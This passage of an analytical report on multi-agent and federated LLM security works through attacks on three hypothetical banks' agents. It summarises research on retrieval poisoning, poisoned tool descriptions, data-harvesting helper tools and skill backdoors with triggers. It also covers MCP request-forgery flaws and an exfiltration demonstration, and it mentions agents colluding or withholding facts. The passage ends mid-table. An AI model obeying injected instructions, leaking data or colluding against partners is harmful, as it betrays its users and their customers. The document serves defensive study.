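Bank A has the best chance of noticing, because it could compare the email with bank B's answer. Bank B cannot check, since it never sees the email. A check that judges each call separately would miss the connection, and a search for copied text would miss a paraphrase.

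Ko and colleagues describe this as a problem of provenance. Once a model has processed text from several organisations, its output has no label showing which input caused it. Each organisation also keeps its own logs, so no one can trace the whole chain. Information-flow control is meant to fill this gap by keeping labels outside the model.

### Getting a planted document read

An agent will certainly open a file that an applicant uploads, but it will read a poisoned email among thousands only if a search retrieves it. The search usually returns the few documents whose embeddings are most similar to the query's. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* that most earlier tests skipped this step and gave the malicious text directly to the model.

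One experiment added malicious texts, one at a time, to 11 standard document collections and checked whether each appeared in the top five results. Unmodified texts never did. The attack then added a short prefix of tokens, chosen to make the whole text resemble an expected question. On seven of the collections, five to ten tokens made retrieval nearly certain. Preparing a text for one question cost about $0.21 on OpenAI's embedding model, and the attacker did not need to see any of the other documents.

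The size of the collection made no clear difference, since one with 5.4 million documents was as vulnerable as one with 36,000. Strong competition from relevant documents made attacks harder, as did the attacker's uncertainty about the search software. A string prepared with one small open model worked only 10% of the time against OpenAI's model.

The researchers tested complete attacks on one Enron employee's mailbox. They wrote ten ordinary questions about its contents, planted one email for each, and ran every attack five times. The table shows the success rates of their strongest search method.

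| Harmful action | Agents | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a phishing link to all contacts | One | 98% | 84% |
| Run a script that sends out private keys | One | 2% | 22% |
| Run a script that sends out private keys | Several | 80% | 36% |

Chang and colleagues suggest that a group of agents is more vulnerable because each agent sees only part of the task. The agent that runs code receives the script from another agent it trusts and never sees the email the script came from. This explanation is plausible and would also apply to banks that act on each other's messages. But the tests with several agents also used different software and a differently worded attack, so adding agents may not account for all of the rise from 2% to 80%.

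As a single agent, GPT-4o rarely ran the suspicious script but almost always sent the harmful emails. Theft through bank A's email tool is much more like sending those emails than running the script, so the low rate of script execution also offers little reassurance.

The experiment covered one mailbox, two older models and one kind of search. Systems that also match keywords or re-rank their results might resist the attack better. Chang and colleagues tried three simple defences at the search stage, including rewording the user's query and filtering out unnatural text, and adapted the attack to defeat each one.

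### Poisoned descriptions and harvesting tools

A malicious tool provider can reach the model more easily, because the software puts the tool's description into the model's context before the model chooses a tool. *Think Twice Before You Act* reports that a poisoned description can steer an agent even if the agent never calls that tool, and that existing defences against prompt injection work poorly against this attack. A poisoned tool could therefore harm Bank A even if the bank's logs show that the tool was never used.

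*Les Dissonances* (Li, Cui et al., 2026) studied a subtler attack in which one tool harvests data that belongs to another. The provider describes the malicious tool as a helper for a popular one, for instance to prepare the popular tool's input or check its output. The agent then calls the helper just before or after the popular tool and passes it whatever data its arguments specify.

Bank A has already learned to normalise the spelling of foreign names before it searches the registry. A provider could offer a tool that does this but also asks for the applicant's address and date of birth "to avoid mismatches". The tool would return correctly spelled names, the search would work, and each call would fit the task, but the provider would receive a customer's details every time.

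Li and colleagues built a program that creates such helpers automatically and tested it on 66 real tools from the popular agent frameworks LangChain and LlamaIndex. The agents ran on GPT-4o.

| Attack | Vulnerable tools, out of 66 |
|---|---|
| The agent called the malicious helper | 50 (76%) |
| The helper obtained data connected with the target tool | 48 (73%) |
| The helper altered the target tool's input or results | 45 (68%) |

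The last two figures are shares of all 66 tools, although the paper's introduction presents them as shares of the 50 in the first row. Among those 50, harvesting worked against 96%. A tool counted as vulnerable if an attack succeeded in at least one of five rounds, a low bar that many attacks exceeded. When the helper ran before its target, the agent called the helper at a median rate of 100% in both frameworks.

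The researchers then added defences and attacked ten of the tools again. With the helper placed before its target, harvesting succeeded 49% of the time without a defence and 50% to 59% with one of four existing defences. AirGap, which is designed to strip unnecessary data from tool calls, probably failed because the helper's description made the data look necessary. Most of the others look for instructions that are out of place, and a helper that works as described contains few of those.

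Stronger models were more vulnerable in this study. Agents called a helper placed before its target 26% of the time with Llama-4-Scout, 58% with GPT-OSS-120B and 75% with GPT-4o. Llama-4-Scout's rate was lower partly because it often misunderstood the order of the tools or wrote invalid calls. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but the result is a reason not to expect better models alone to solve the problem.

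### Fourteen attacks on six agents

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, compared attacks through users, tools and other agents in a six-agent system that analysed financial filings. An orchestrator assigned the work, and the other five agents retrieved documents, ran code, analysed data, checked compliance and wrote the output. The attacker controlled content that at least one agent processed, but did not control any of the agents.

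The researchers wrote 50 versions of each of 14 attacks and refined the ones that failed at first. An attack succeeded if the target agent did something outside its permitted role. All the agents had instructions to reject unauthorised requests.

| Route | Attacks and success rates | Average |
|---|---|---|
| User input | Overriding instructions 22%; posing as the system 18%; changing the task 16% | 19% |
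| Tools | Poisoned documents 48%; poisoned responses from outside services 44%; instructions in altered output formats 38%; poisoned tool descriptions 42% | 43% |
| Messages between agents | Instructions in an agent's answer 36%; long messages that crowd out the receiver's instructions 28%; imitation of system messages 34%; redirected delegation 26% | 31% |
| Orchestrator | Sending tasks to the wrong agent 32%; corrupting the combined result 28%; preventing a task from ending 24% | 28% |

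The 14 attacks averaged about 31%. Content that arrived through tools was the most dangerous, which fits Ye and colleagues' explanation, since an agent has to read such content closely to do its work.

These rates probably overstate the danger for a typical model. Paul and Nandy tested every attack on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B and reported only the highest of the three results. This raises the figure even when the models are equally vulnerable. If all three had a true rate of 40%, the highest of three results from 50 attempts each would average about 46%. The models also date from 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

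Paul and Nandy then tested four defences:

- **Message signing** attaches a cryptographic signature and a record of origin to every message, and agents set aside unsigned messages.
- **Sanitising** checks the format and length of each message at every agent's boundary and uses a classifier to look for instructions.
- **Restricted tools** limit each agent to the tools its role requires, with enforcement outside the model.
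- **Anomaly detection** uses a separate monitor that reads all the traffic and looks for unusual recipients, volumes or sequences.

| Defence | User input | Tools | Messages | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Message signing | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Sanitising | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Restricted tools | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Anomaly detection | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
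| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

The paper puts the overall fall at 31.2% to 4.2%. The last row doesn't quite support the second figure, because weighting its rates by the number of attacks on each route gives

(3 × 3.8 + 4 × 4.6 + 4 × 1.2 + 3 × 3.4) / 14 = 3.2%

The improvement is large either way. The message-signing result is harder to accept. A signature proves which agent sent a message, but an agent that has obeyed a planted instruction will sign its harmful messages too. Paul and Nandy say that signing prevents three of the four attacks through messages. If the fourth, the overlong message, still succeeded 28% of the time, the average success rate across the four would be at least 7%, but they report 2.8%. The test may have used injected messages without valid signatures, which would make signing look more effective than it is against a compromised peer.

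Tool restrictions stopped every observed attempt to use a forbidden tool. They would not stop the theft from bank B described above, because bank A's agent used only permitted tools.

The defences added about 0.2 seconds to a 15-message workflow that normally took 4.8 seconds. False alarms could be a more serious problem. The sanitiser's classifier raised them 2.3% of the time, and if that rate applied independently to each of the 15 messages, about 30% of harmless workflows would trigger at least one.

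All four defences were tested against a fixed set of attacks, and Paul and Nandy acknowledge that an attacker who adapts to the defences might do better. They cite a review of 78 studies in which adaptive attacks beat leading defences more than 85% of the time.

The system also had a single operator, who could install the same sanitiser everywhere, set every agent's permissions and let one monitor read all the messages. The three banks could each restrict their own agents and agree on signatures, but none of them could run such a monitor without reading the others' confidential traffic.

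### Poisoned contributions to shared text

A planted document usually affects the agent that reads it during one task, while a shared skill or tool description affects every agent that loads it for as long as it stays in the library. If bank C contributes a harmful rule for checking business licences, the agents of banks A and B will apply it to their own customers without any further action by bank C.

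An agent should ignore orders in a tool's output, but it is supposed to follow its skills. Better recognition of roles would therefore not solve the problem of poisoned skills, which reach the agent through the right channel and with the right label.

An attacker may not even need to write the skill. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor*, attacked agents that improve their own skills after each batch of tasks. The attacker could only submit tasks, and tried to make the agent derive a harmful rule from them that would apply whenever a later task contained a certain trigger. Lin and colleagues divide such an attack into four stages:

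1. The agent writes the rule into a skill.
2. It loads that skill when the trigger appears.
3. It follows the rule.
4. The rule has the intended effect.

A simple version of the attack, which revised the tasks according to overall success, worked 28.8% of the time on average and failed completely in three of eight settings. In one failure, a revision got the rule into the skills more often, but the agent then stopped loading the skill that contained it. The researchers report that their improved method, BadEvolve, which finds the stage at which an attempt failed, did substantially better.

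An applicant might therefore be able to plant a rule in bank A's skills, which bank A would then share with its partners in good faith. But Lin and colleagues did not study federations, and their attacker also supplied the reference answer for each poisoned task. A bank's applicants would not normally decide whether the bank had handled their case correctly.

### When clients report their own scores

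In Yang and colleagues' FederatedSkill, each client sends a score with its patch. The server uses this score to determine whether the client has mastered a kind of task and whether its method is worth passing on. The server cannot recalculate the score because the task record stays with the client.

Bank C could therefore upload a harmful rule with a perfect score for a task its agent never did. The server's agent would have reason to treat the rule as proven and copy it into the other banks' libraries. The server logs the source, score and justification for every change, so the banks could trace a bad rule to bank C once they noticed it.

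*FedSkillGit* adds a test before publication. The server sends each new version of the shared skill to the clients, which try it on their private cases and return only their success rates. The server publishes the version if the combined result is at least as good as before.

Suppose the current skill succeeds 80% of the time at each bank, and the server takes a simple average. A new version containing bank C's rule lowers the rate to 75% at banks A and B and leaves it at 80% at bank C. If every bank reports honestly, the average is 76.7% and the server rejects the version. If bank C reports 95% instead, the average becomes 81.7% and the server publishes it.

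Bank C could also block improvements by reporting false failures. FedSkillGit stops after two rounds in a row without an accepted version, so one client with enough influence on the average could end the process early.

The test still makes an attack harder than in FederatedSkill, since banks A and B try the new version themselves and bank C has to outweigh their results. It protects less well against a rule that causes harm only in rare cases, because such a rule might not change any bank's success rate.

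In 2025, Ko and colleagues predicted a similar problem. If one organisation's agent learns from a corrupted reward, it can pass the distorted goal to other organisations' agents through shared learning, and no single organisation sees enough of the process to notice.

Verifying the scores would not be enough either. In *SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), the attacker used only task records that were genuine, successful and verified. The attacker chose records in which a certain behaviour had been right under the circumstances and added notes attributing the success to that behaviour. The agent that wrote the skill then included the behaviour but left out the circumstances.

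For example, skipping a second ownership check is correct for a business with one owner. A skill built from enough of these successful cases might have agents skip the check for every company. Each record would pass inspection, and the harm would come only from the generalisation.

The attack succeeded 95.71% of the time across three benchmarks. In a preliminary test of cruder attacks, which put the harmful behaviour directly into the records, the skill-writing process rejected 24 of 36 attempts, kept part of the behaviour in nine and kept all of it in three. Zhang and colleagues did not test a federation, but a dishonest client in one would have at least as much freedom as their attacker, because it chooses its own records and writes the patch itself.

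In ordinary federated learning, the server can sometimes find bad contributions by comparing clients' updates. In *Safe-FedLLM* (2026), the shared model became significantly less safe when 20% of clients were malicious, but the server could distinguish the malicious weight updates from the honest ones by their pattern. Similar methods discard updates that lie far from the rest.

Agents that hold different evidence are harder to compare. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026), which concerns agents that exchange internal model states, notes that an honest agent can be the outlier because it saw something the others did not. For example, if bank C is the first to encounter a new kind of fraud, its warning will differ from anything banks A and B send, and a rule that discards outliers would remove the round's most useful contribution.

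A dishonest coordinator does not need these tricks, because it writes the merged text itself. If FederatedSkill's server gave bank A a harmful rule, bank A could not detect it by comparing its library with bank B's, because the libraries are supposed to differ. FedSkillGit uses a single shared skill, so banks using it could at least check that they all received the same text.

### Seven challenges between organisations

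Most of the experiments above leave out the conflicts and divided oversight that come with separate owners. Ko and colleagues describe seven security challenges that result from these conditions. The table applies each challenge to the three banks.

| Challenge | What could happen |
|---|---|
| Unvetted grouping | A fourth bank's agent joins a case at short notice, and its model contains a hidden backdoor |
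| Collusion | The agents of banks A and B coordinate against bank C through messages that look harmless |
| Conflicting incentives | Bank C's agent withholds a fact because its owner would lose a customer |
| Misaligned self-tuning | Bank C rewards quick approvals, and its shared lessons make the other agents less careful |
| Obscure provenance | Bank B acts on a false statement that began in a document at bank A, and neither can trace it |
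| Context bypass | Banks B and C each give a permitted answer, and together the answers reveal a secret |
| Confidentiality and integrity | An applicant alters an encrypted service's result after decrypting it, and no bank can prove what the original was |

Several of these challenges weaken familiar defences. A vote among agents works poorly against collusion, since two dishonest banks out of three are a majority. Pooling the logs would help with provenance, but Ko and colleagues note that legal and privacy rules forbid organisations from sharing them wholesale. The last challenge is a side effect of protecting privacy, because a service that never sees its result in readable form cannot vouch for it later.

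Ko and colleagues' position paper includes no experiments, so it does not show how often such failures would occur. They nevertheless urge developers to pause large-scale deployment until defences exist. They propose at least one defence for each challenge, including hidden signatures in each agent's text and a score for how trustworthy each partner is.

Some of the proposals would bring back the central authority that the banks lack. For example, Ko and colleagues suggest countering context bypass with a firewall model that reads the entire conversation between the agents, but they don't explain who would run it.

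## Vulnerabilities found in deployed agent systems

Researchers have found many flaws in the software that connects deployed agents to tools and to each other, but few documented attacks have harmed anyone. Most of the flaws that the software's owners have confirmed are familiar programming errors, such as failing to check a web address or a login. Prompt injection makes some of these errors more dangerous by giving outsiders a way to reach them. There appears to be no documented case of an attack or leak through text updates shared between organisations.

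The table sorts the main cases by three kinds of evidence, which news reports often mix. In a demonstration, researchers attack a system they set up themselves. A confirmed vulnerability is a flaw that the software's owner has acknowledged, usually by fixing it. An attack in the wild comes from a real attacker.

| Evidence | Cases |
|---|---|
| Demonstration | A tool server steals WhatsApp messages through another, legitimate tool; a hostile agent manipulates another over A2A |
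| Confirmed vulnerability | MCP servers at Google and four other organisations fetch pages without checking where an address leads; a Google-built agent passes an attacker's text to a more privileged one |
| Attack in the wild | Attackers exploit a faulty login check in LiteLLM; someone publishes an MCP server with a backdoor |

Demonstrations can be mistaken for real breaches. SnailSploit's *MCP vs A2A Attack Surface*, for example, lists the WhatsApp case among "documented real-world breaches", but a security company staged it as a demonstration.

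### One type of flaw at five organisations

In October 2026, the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin announced that five organisations had fixed the same type of flaw in their MCP servers after he reported it. The organisations were Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, France's interministerial digital directorate (DINUM) and the Indonesian city of Tangerang (Stanciuc, *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, 2026).

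The flaw, called server-side request forgery, is that an MCP server fetches whatever is at the address an agent gives it, without checking where the address leads. Suppose bank A has a tool that downloads company documents and runs inside the bank's network, where it can reach machines that outsiders cannot. An applicant could plant an instruction in an application for bank A's agent to download a "certificate" from the address of an internal payroll system. If the agent complied, the tool would return the payroll page to the agent, which might then include it in an email to the applicant.

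A simple check of an address before a tool connects to it may not be enough to keep the tool from reaching internal machines. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, describes two ways around such a check. An outside site can pass the check and then redirect the tool to an internal machine. An attacker can also change where a domain name points between the check and the connection, which is called DNS rebinding.

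Google's case is the best documented. Its MCP Toolbox for Databases followed redirects without checking the destination. Google's entry in the public register of software vulnerabilities, *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (MITRE, 2026), describes the flaw and credits Mohiuddin. The fix added lists of allowed and blocked addresses and a guard against DNS rebinding. Google rated the flaw's severity 8.0 out of 10, and NIST's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026) gives no separate US government score. When the register published the entry in July, neither Google nor the US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded any exploitation.

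The details for the other four organisations come from Mohiuddin's own account. JPMorgan's documentation search server had two tools that fetched content. One accepted only approved domains, but the other fetched any address. JPMorgan confirmed the medium-severity finding and deployed a fix. Weaviate restricted one module's settings to Google's own hosts. DINUM's server, which gives agents access to France's open-data platform, fetched addresses that came with the data. Mohiuddin also has unresolved findings for five US federal MCP servers, including one for veterans' claims.

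In May 2026, Mohiuddin predicted that teams that shared no code or owner would make this mistake independently, and the five cases fit that prediction. JPMorgan adapted its server from an Amazon project that never fetched the caller's address, so it did not inherit the error. However, Mohiuddin chose which servers to examine, and without the number of servers that passed, the five cases cannot show how common the flaw is.

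### Whether instructions passed between agents

Mohiuddin presents the flaw as part of a larger attack that he calls protocol pivoting. The attacker enters through one protocol and uses the trust between agents to reach something available only through another. His draft describes four steps:

1. An injected instruction enters content that an agent reads.
2. The agent calls an MCP tool against an internal service.
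3. The agent delegates a task over A2A to a second agent, which trusts it.
4. The second agent negotiates with an outside service in the first agent's name.

In step 3, the second agent receives the attacker's instruction as an ordinary work request. For example, bank A's document-reading agent might ask its payments agent to refund a fee to a certain account. The receiving agent may check such a request less strictly than one from outside, according to Antipov's (2026) Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP*.

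The five organisations confirmed only part of this chain. Their fixes concern where a single server sends its requests, which is step 2. Google's entry also supports step 1, because it names a malicious prompt as one way to supply the crafted address. Steps 3 and 4 rest on Mohiuddin's analysis. His May preprint, *Protocol Pivoting* (2026), presents three scenarios, and the scanner in his June draft had found flaws only on test servers built to contain them. Antipov's headline, which means that AI agents have learned to infect each other with commands, goes further than the owners' statements.

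PointGuard AI's *Google ADK Lets Low-Trust Agents Influence Privileged Automation* describes an attack on agents built with Google's Agent Development Kit. Researchers put instructions in a pull request, a proposed code change. A low-privilege agent read the request and passed the text to a more privileged agent, which could have approved malicious code. Google closed the reported routes before the case became public. PointGuard AI, which sells security for AI systems, describes possible damage but no actual victims.

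The security company PromptArmor demonstrated an attack on Google's coding tool Antigravity. Instructions in tiny type on a web page made the main agent collect passwords and code, and a browser subagent then leaked them by visiting the attacker's site. The developer Simon Willison described the attack in 2025.

The other demonstration is closer to a federation because the hostile agent was a remote partner connected over A2A. PECB, a certification company, attributes it to Unit 42, the research group of security company Palo Alto Networks. The remote agent used earlier turns to adapt its instructions as the conversation went on, and the user saw none of these exchanges. A filter that checks each message separately would have trouble catching such an attack because no single message has to contain the whole instruction.

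### The WhatsApp demonstration

On 1 April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs warned of attacks through tool descriptions in its *MCP Security Notification* (2025). Six days later, it published *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), which shows how a malicious tool server can steal a user's message history without any fault in WhatsApp's encryption. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) explains how the attack worked:

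1. The user's agent had access to a legitimate MCP server for WhatsApp. The user added a second server, which offered a "random fact of the day".
2. The second server behaved normally at first, then changed its tool's description.
3. The new description told the agent to send WhatsApp conversations to the attacker's telephone number.
4. The agent did so with the legitimate WhatsApp tool, in what looked like an ordinary message.

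Asking the user to approve the malicious tool's calls would not have stopped the theft, because the tool did not have to send anything itself. Encryption did not help either, because it protects messages from outsiders on the network and the agent was allowed to read them. Invariant Labs released working code that others could use to reproduce the attack, and advertised its own MCP scanner on the same page.

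Later that month, the security firm Trail of Bits described a variant in *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025). A malicious tool description contained an instruction to forward the whole conversation once the user typed a common phrase, such as "thank you". An attacker could also choose a trigger that appears only with valuable data, such as a password or the name of an internal project, so a short test of the tool would probably find nothing wrong.

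MCP has changed considerably since then. Its July 2026 version is stateless, so a server can handle each request without remembering a session. Gal Meiri, a security researcher at Akamai, which sells security services, wrote that the update removes major older security problems but leaves developers to build the critical security boundaries. Statelessness does not by itself prevent the WhatsApp attack, because the model still has to read tool descriptions to choose a tool.

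Malicious servers can also attack the software around the model. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) describes a flaw in the official Python library for building MCP software. A malicious server could use it to redirect the login exchange and steal the credentials. Versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0 fix the flaw.

### The July 2026 cases

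*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams published attacks on agents within about ten days in July 2026. One of them, the firm Manifold Security, studied Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, which has nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks. The assistant did not check whether a click was real, so any other browser extension could forge one with six lines of code and make the assistant read the user's email, documents and calendar. If the user had allowed the assistant to act without asking, it read them silently. The attacker could misuse the agent's access to other services without injecting any text of their own.

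According to a second July report, *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent* (Fadilpašić, 2026), an attacker with a single editing permission on Google's platform for building agents could compromise one agent and then take over every other agent in the same project. This is a serious weakness inside one organisation, but it does not show that the attacker could reach a partner's agents, which would normally belong to a separate project.

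### Ordinary bugs and real attacks

Many confirmed flaws in MCP software have little to do with language models. Akamai found unsafe database queries, missing login checks and exposed data in three MCP servers for databases. A flaw in the server for Apache Pinot received the maximum severity score of 10. IBM's October 2026 bulletin on Langflow, a program for building agents, listed a flaw that gave anyone an administrator's session without a password, as Trent explains in *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (2026). An earlier fix had shortened these sessions, but Langflow still issued them without a password.

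CISA added the first MCP flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities on 2 September 2026, according to Digital Matters' *The First MCP Flaw in the KEV Catalog Was an Authentication Check* (2026). The flaw was in an authentication check in LiteLLM, which routes requests to language models. In some cases, LiteLLM's MCP endpoint replaced a caller's missing credentials with an empty record instead of refusing access, so attackers did not need to manipulate a model.

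In September 2025, a backdoor was discovered in postmark-mcp, a published MCP server package. The security company CloudSEK calls it the first confirmed malicious MCP server in the wild. A backdoor in a tool's code works even if the model follows none of the injected instructions it receives, because the tool already receives the data in each call.

These cases matter to federated agents because a flaw in one bank's tools can expose information its partners have shared with it. But the cases are weak evidence of how often injected instructions succeed against deployed agents. Measuring that would require a count of real injection attacks and their outcomes.

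### How common the flaws and attacks are

BlueRock Security scanned more than 7,000 MCP servers and found a request-forgery weakness in 36.7% of them. CloudTweaks (2026) cautions that this figure applies to one pattern in one collection and is not an industry-wide rate. OX, another security company, indexed 15,465 servers and found that marketplaces had vetted none of them, as The Hacker News reported in *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026). Some of these servers had expired domain names, which a stranger could perhaps register to receive the agents' calls.

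New flaws of the same kind continue to appear. On 2 December 2026, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-141591* (2026) listed one in the mcp-fetch-server functions meant to check addresses. The flaw had a severity of 9.2 and no known exploitation.

Such scans can show what share of servers have weaknesses, but they count software weaknesses rather than attacks. A vulnerable server may hold no private data or be unreachable by outsiders. The companies that run the scans also sell protection, which gives them a reason to publicise high figures.

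Counts of injection attempts are even harder to interpret. The security company Check Point reported a steep rise in detections of indirect prompt injection in spring 2026, according to SmarterArticles. A detection may be a blocked attack, a researcher's test or a false alarm, so a rise in detections doesn't necessarily mean a rise in thefts. Check Point also sells security products, and its customers are not a random sample of the people who use agents.

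Estimating the risk to an average agent requires dividing the number of successful attacks by the number of tasks that agents carry out, but neither number is public. Individual reports cannot replace them, because researchers tend to probe popular products and code they can inspect. A bank's private agents could be safer or less safe than the ones researchers probe. Successful thefts may also go unnoticed, since each step can look normal in the logs.

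### Agents that belong to different owners

Nearly all of these cases involve agents or tools that one person or organisation set up. The malicious A2A partner comes closest to a federation, but it was a demonstration. SnailSploit also mentions leaks between customers of Asana, which makes work-management software. Such leaks cross an organisational border, but they can happen without any agents talking to each other if a shared service fails to keep its customers' data separate.

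Agents with different owners have begun to exchange private details in everyday use. Hylak's *Agent to Agent communication is coming. How will it work?* (2026) collects posts from September 2026 by users of a personal agent called Instinct. One user asked the agent to get a Netflix code from a sister's agent, and another used it to plan a surprise with a partner's agent. These are anecdotes, and no attacker was involved. Hylak worries that an agent that knows everything about its owner must judge for itself which questions another agent may ask.

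None of these incidents involves text updates. The evidence that a poisoned skill can spread, or that a shared lesson can reveal a customer's identity, still comes from experiments and audits. The lack of such incidents may mean that these attacks are rare, but federations that share learned text are also new, and few outsiders can inspect them.

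## Tests of defences in which a trusted party reads the messages

A trusted party that reads all messages between agents can decide what each recipient needs and notice when individually harmless answers together reveal a secret. In tests with invented data, such parties greatly reduced improper disclosure. But the trusted party holds all the information the federation is meant to keep separate, and if it is a language model, outsiders can try to inject instructions into it. Secure hardware can hide the data from whoever operates the trusted party, but the trusted party can still misjudge what to share.

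### What one reader could notice

In the theft from bank B described earlier, every party's log looked normal. A trusted party that saw both bank B's answer and bank A's email to the applicant could have compared them and stopped the email. It could also have noticed someone asking one agent for the highest salary in bank A's compliance department and another for the name of the best-paid employee.

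*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes a similar gap in the screens on which people approve agents' actions. Each agent's screen lists its own tools, but no screen lists the whole sequence when one agent's work triggers another's. The researchers drafted their list of threats with generative AI and had an expert review it, so the list describes possible failures but doesn't measure how often they occur.

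### A filter that matches data to roles

In March 2025, Shi and colleagues proposed EPEAgents, a privacy filter that runs as an extra agent on a trusted server. It works as follows:

1. Each working agent sends the server a description of its role.
2. The filter, which holds the full user profiles, compares this role with the fields in each profile.
3. It sends each agent only the fields that match its role.
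4. The agents' intermediate answers also pass through the filter before other agents receive them.
5. If the filter withholds something an agent needs, a trusted third party can ask the user for permission. An agent that arranges a delivery of medicine, for example, may need the patient's home address.

If the banks used this filter for Olena Marchenko's application, an agent that checks identity would receive her date of birth but not her repayment history, which would go to an agent that assesses credit.

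Shi and colleagues tested the filter with 25 synthetic user profiles and 21,750 samples from finance and medicine. Three working agents handled each task. Some questions tested whether the system still gave correct answers, and others were requests for information outside an agent's role. The table shows results for multiple-choice finance questions when the same model ran the agents and the filter.

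| Model | Correct answers, without and with the filter | Privacy score without the filter | Privacy score with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o1 | 95.1% / 96.6% | 15.89% | 97.62% |
| Claude-3.5 | 86.3% / 86.9% | 13.68% | 85.64% |
| GPT-4o | 80.7% / 81.6% | 11.24% | 75.27% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 70.4% / 69.8% | 12.38% | 71.26% |
| Gemini-1.5-pro | 68.3% / 68.7% | 13.33% | 65.71% |
| Gemini-1.5 | 60.8% / 61.2% | 11.68% | 55.69% |

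The privacy score depended most on which model ran the filter. When GPT-o1 ran the working agents but Gemini-1.5 ran the filter, the score fell from 97.62% to 58.67%. That was only three points higher than when Gemini-1.5 ran both.

### What the privacy score counts

The privacy score is the share of unauthorised questions that an agent refused to answer. To refuse, the agent had to pick "Refuse to answer" on multiple-choice questions and reply with a fixed sentence, word for word, on open questions.

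The scoring can make the filter look worse than it is. An agent that never received a customer's income might guess it, and the guess counts as a privacy failure even if it is wrong. A refusal that doesn't use the expected wording also fails on the open questions.

The score can also miss leaks. An agent may refuse a direct question but mention the same fact in a message to another agent, as often happened in *AgentLeak*. The score does not cover such messages, or secrets that someone could infer by combining several permitted answers.

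Another problem is that a language model decided which agents needed each field, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that real users might disagree with its labels. The filter removed or obscured fields that lacked the right label. If the same labels were used for scoring, the filter was given the answers to the hardest question, which is who needs which information.

*Selection-Invariant Communication Compilers for Privacy-Aware Multi-Agent LLM Workflows* (2026) replayed messages from *AgentLeak* and found that a filter based on a forbidden list blocked the listed items but left unlisted private values exposed.

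### Keeping a record of past disclosures

EPEAgents matches fields to roles, but a trusted party can also track what each recipient has already learned. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *MNC*, built a monitor that does this. For each request, the application's developer supplies several possible replies, such as a full explanation, a redacted summary or a bare confirmation. The monitor picks the least risky one that still lets the recipient do its job.

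One version also keeps a ledger. It estimates the risk r that an attacker can infer the secret from the disclosures so far, and charges each new disclosure for the increase:

charge = max(0, r(history + new disclosure) − r(history))

Suppose the total budget is 0.5. Revealing the highest salary in the compliance department raises the risk from 0.05 to 0.10, which uses 0.05 of the budget. Naming the best-paid employee would then raise the risk to 0.90, which would use another 0.80. The monitor blocks this second disclosure because the total would exceed the budget. It can also hand the task to a trusted broker, which works with the private data and returns only an approved result.

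Xu and colleagues tested these versions on 400 tasks that depended on private information, including some for which no safe reply existed.

| Method | Tasks with forbidden disclosures | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted sharing | 58.4% | 86.5% |
| Monitor | 4.2% | 68.4% |
| Monitor with ledger | 2.9% | 64.1% |
| Monitor with ledger and broker | 1.6% | 80.4% |

Most of the reduction came from choosing each reply carefully. The ledger added little in this test, but it could matter more over a long series of requests. The broker restored much of the lost task success and handled 41.6% of the tasks.

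The broker did less well in 600 longer runs, in which agents on three small models had to plan and use tools after each reply. Task success was 56.7% with the monitor alone, 47.3% with the ledger, and 37.8% with the ledger and broker. The coordinating agent often could not use the broker's short replies in its plan.

The monitor can also control what happens to a reply after delivery. Xu and colleagues kept the wording the same and changed only the enforcement. Forbidden uses, such as forwarding or storing a reply, succeeded 99.9% of the time without the monitor and 0.4% with it. This works only on channels that the monitor controls, so once bank C has copied a reply into its own system, another bank's monitor cannot restrict its use.

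### The costs of a central reader

A break-in at the trusted party that reads the messages could expose all three banks' data, while a break-in at one bank exposes that bank's data and whatever its partners have sent it. EPEAgents has this problem from the start because its server holds the complete user profiles. The experiment did not keep each owner's raw data under that owner's control, although Shi and colleagues call their system federated.

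A reader that runs on a language model is also open to prompt injection, because it reads text from untrusted people. An applicant could hide a sentence in a document telling the filter that the identity agent also needs repayment histories. If this worked, a single injection would give the attacker access to every bank's data. A dishonest bank might not need an injection, because EPEAgents relies on each agent's description of its own role, and bank C's agent could claim a broader one. Shi and colleagues did not test either attack.

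Rival banks would also have to agree on who runs the reader, what each role may see and who is liable for mistakes. Regulators would probably want a say, since customers' data would go to a new organisation.

### Hiding updates or checking them

Hiding contributions also makes them harder to check, even in ordinary federated learning. *CQSA* (2026) notes that secure aggregation limits the server's ability to detect malicious clients.

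In the earlier example, banks A, B and C used random masks to hide their values of 4, 7 and 1, which added up to 12. If bank C enters 1,000 instead of 1, the total becomes 1,011. The server may detect an unusual total, but it cannot identify which bank caused it.

Without masks, the server can use outlier rejection, which discards updates that lie far from the rest. *Graph Representation-based Model Poisoning on Federated Large Language Models* (2025) describes a common rule called Krum, which adds up each update's distances to its nearest neighbours and selects the update with the smallest total. Suppose five clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 1.5 and 8, and the rule uses the two nearest neighbours:

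| Update | Distances to the two nearest updates | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 and 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 1.0 | 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 1.2 | 0.2 and 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.3 and 0.5 | 0.8 |
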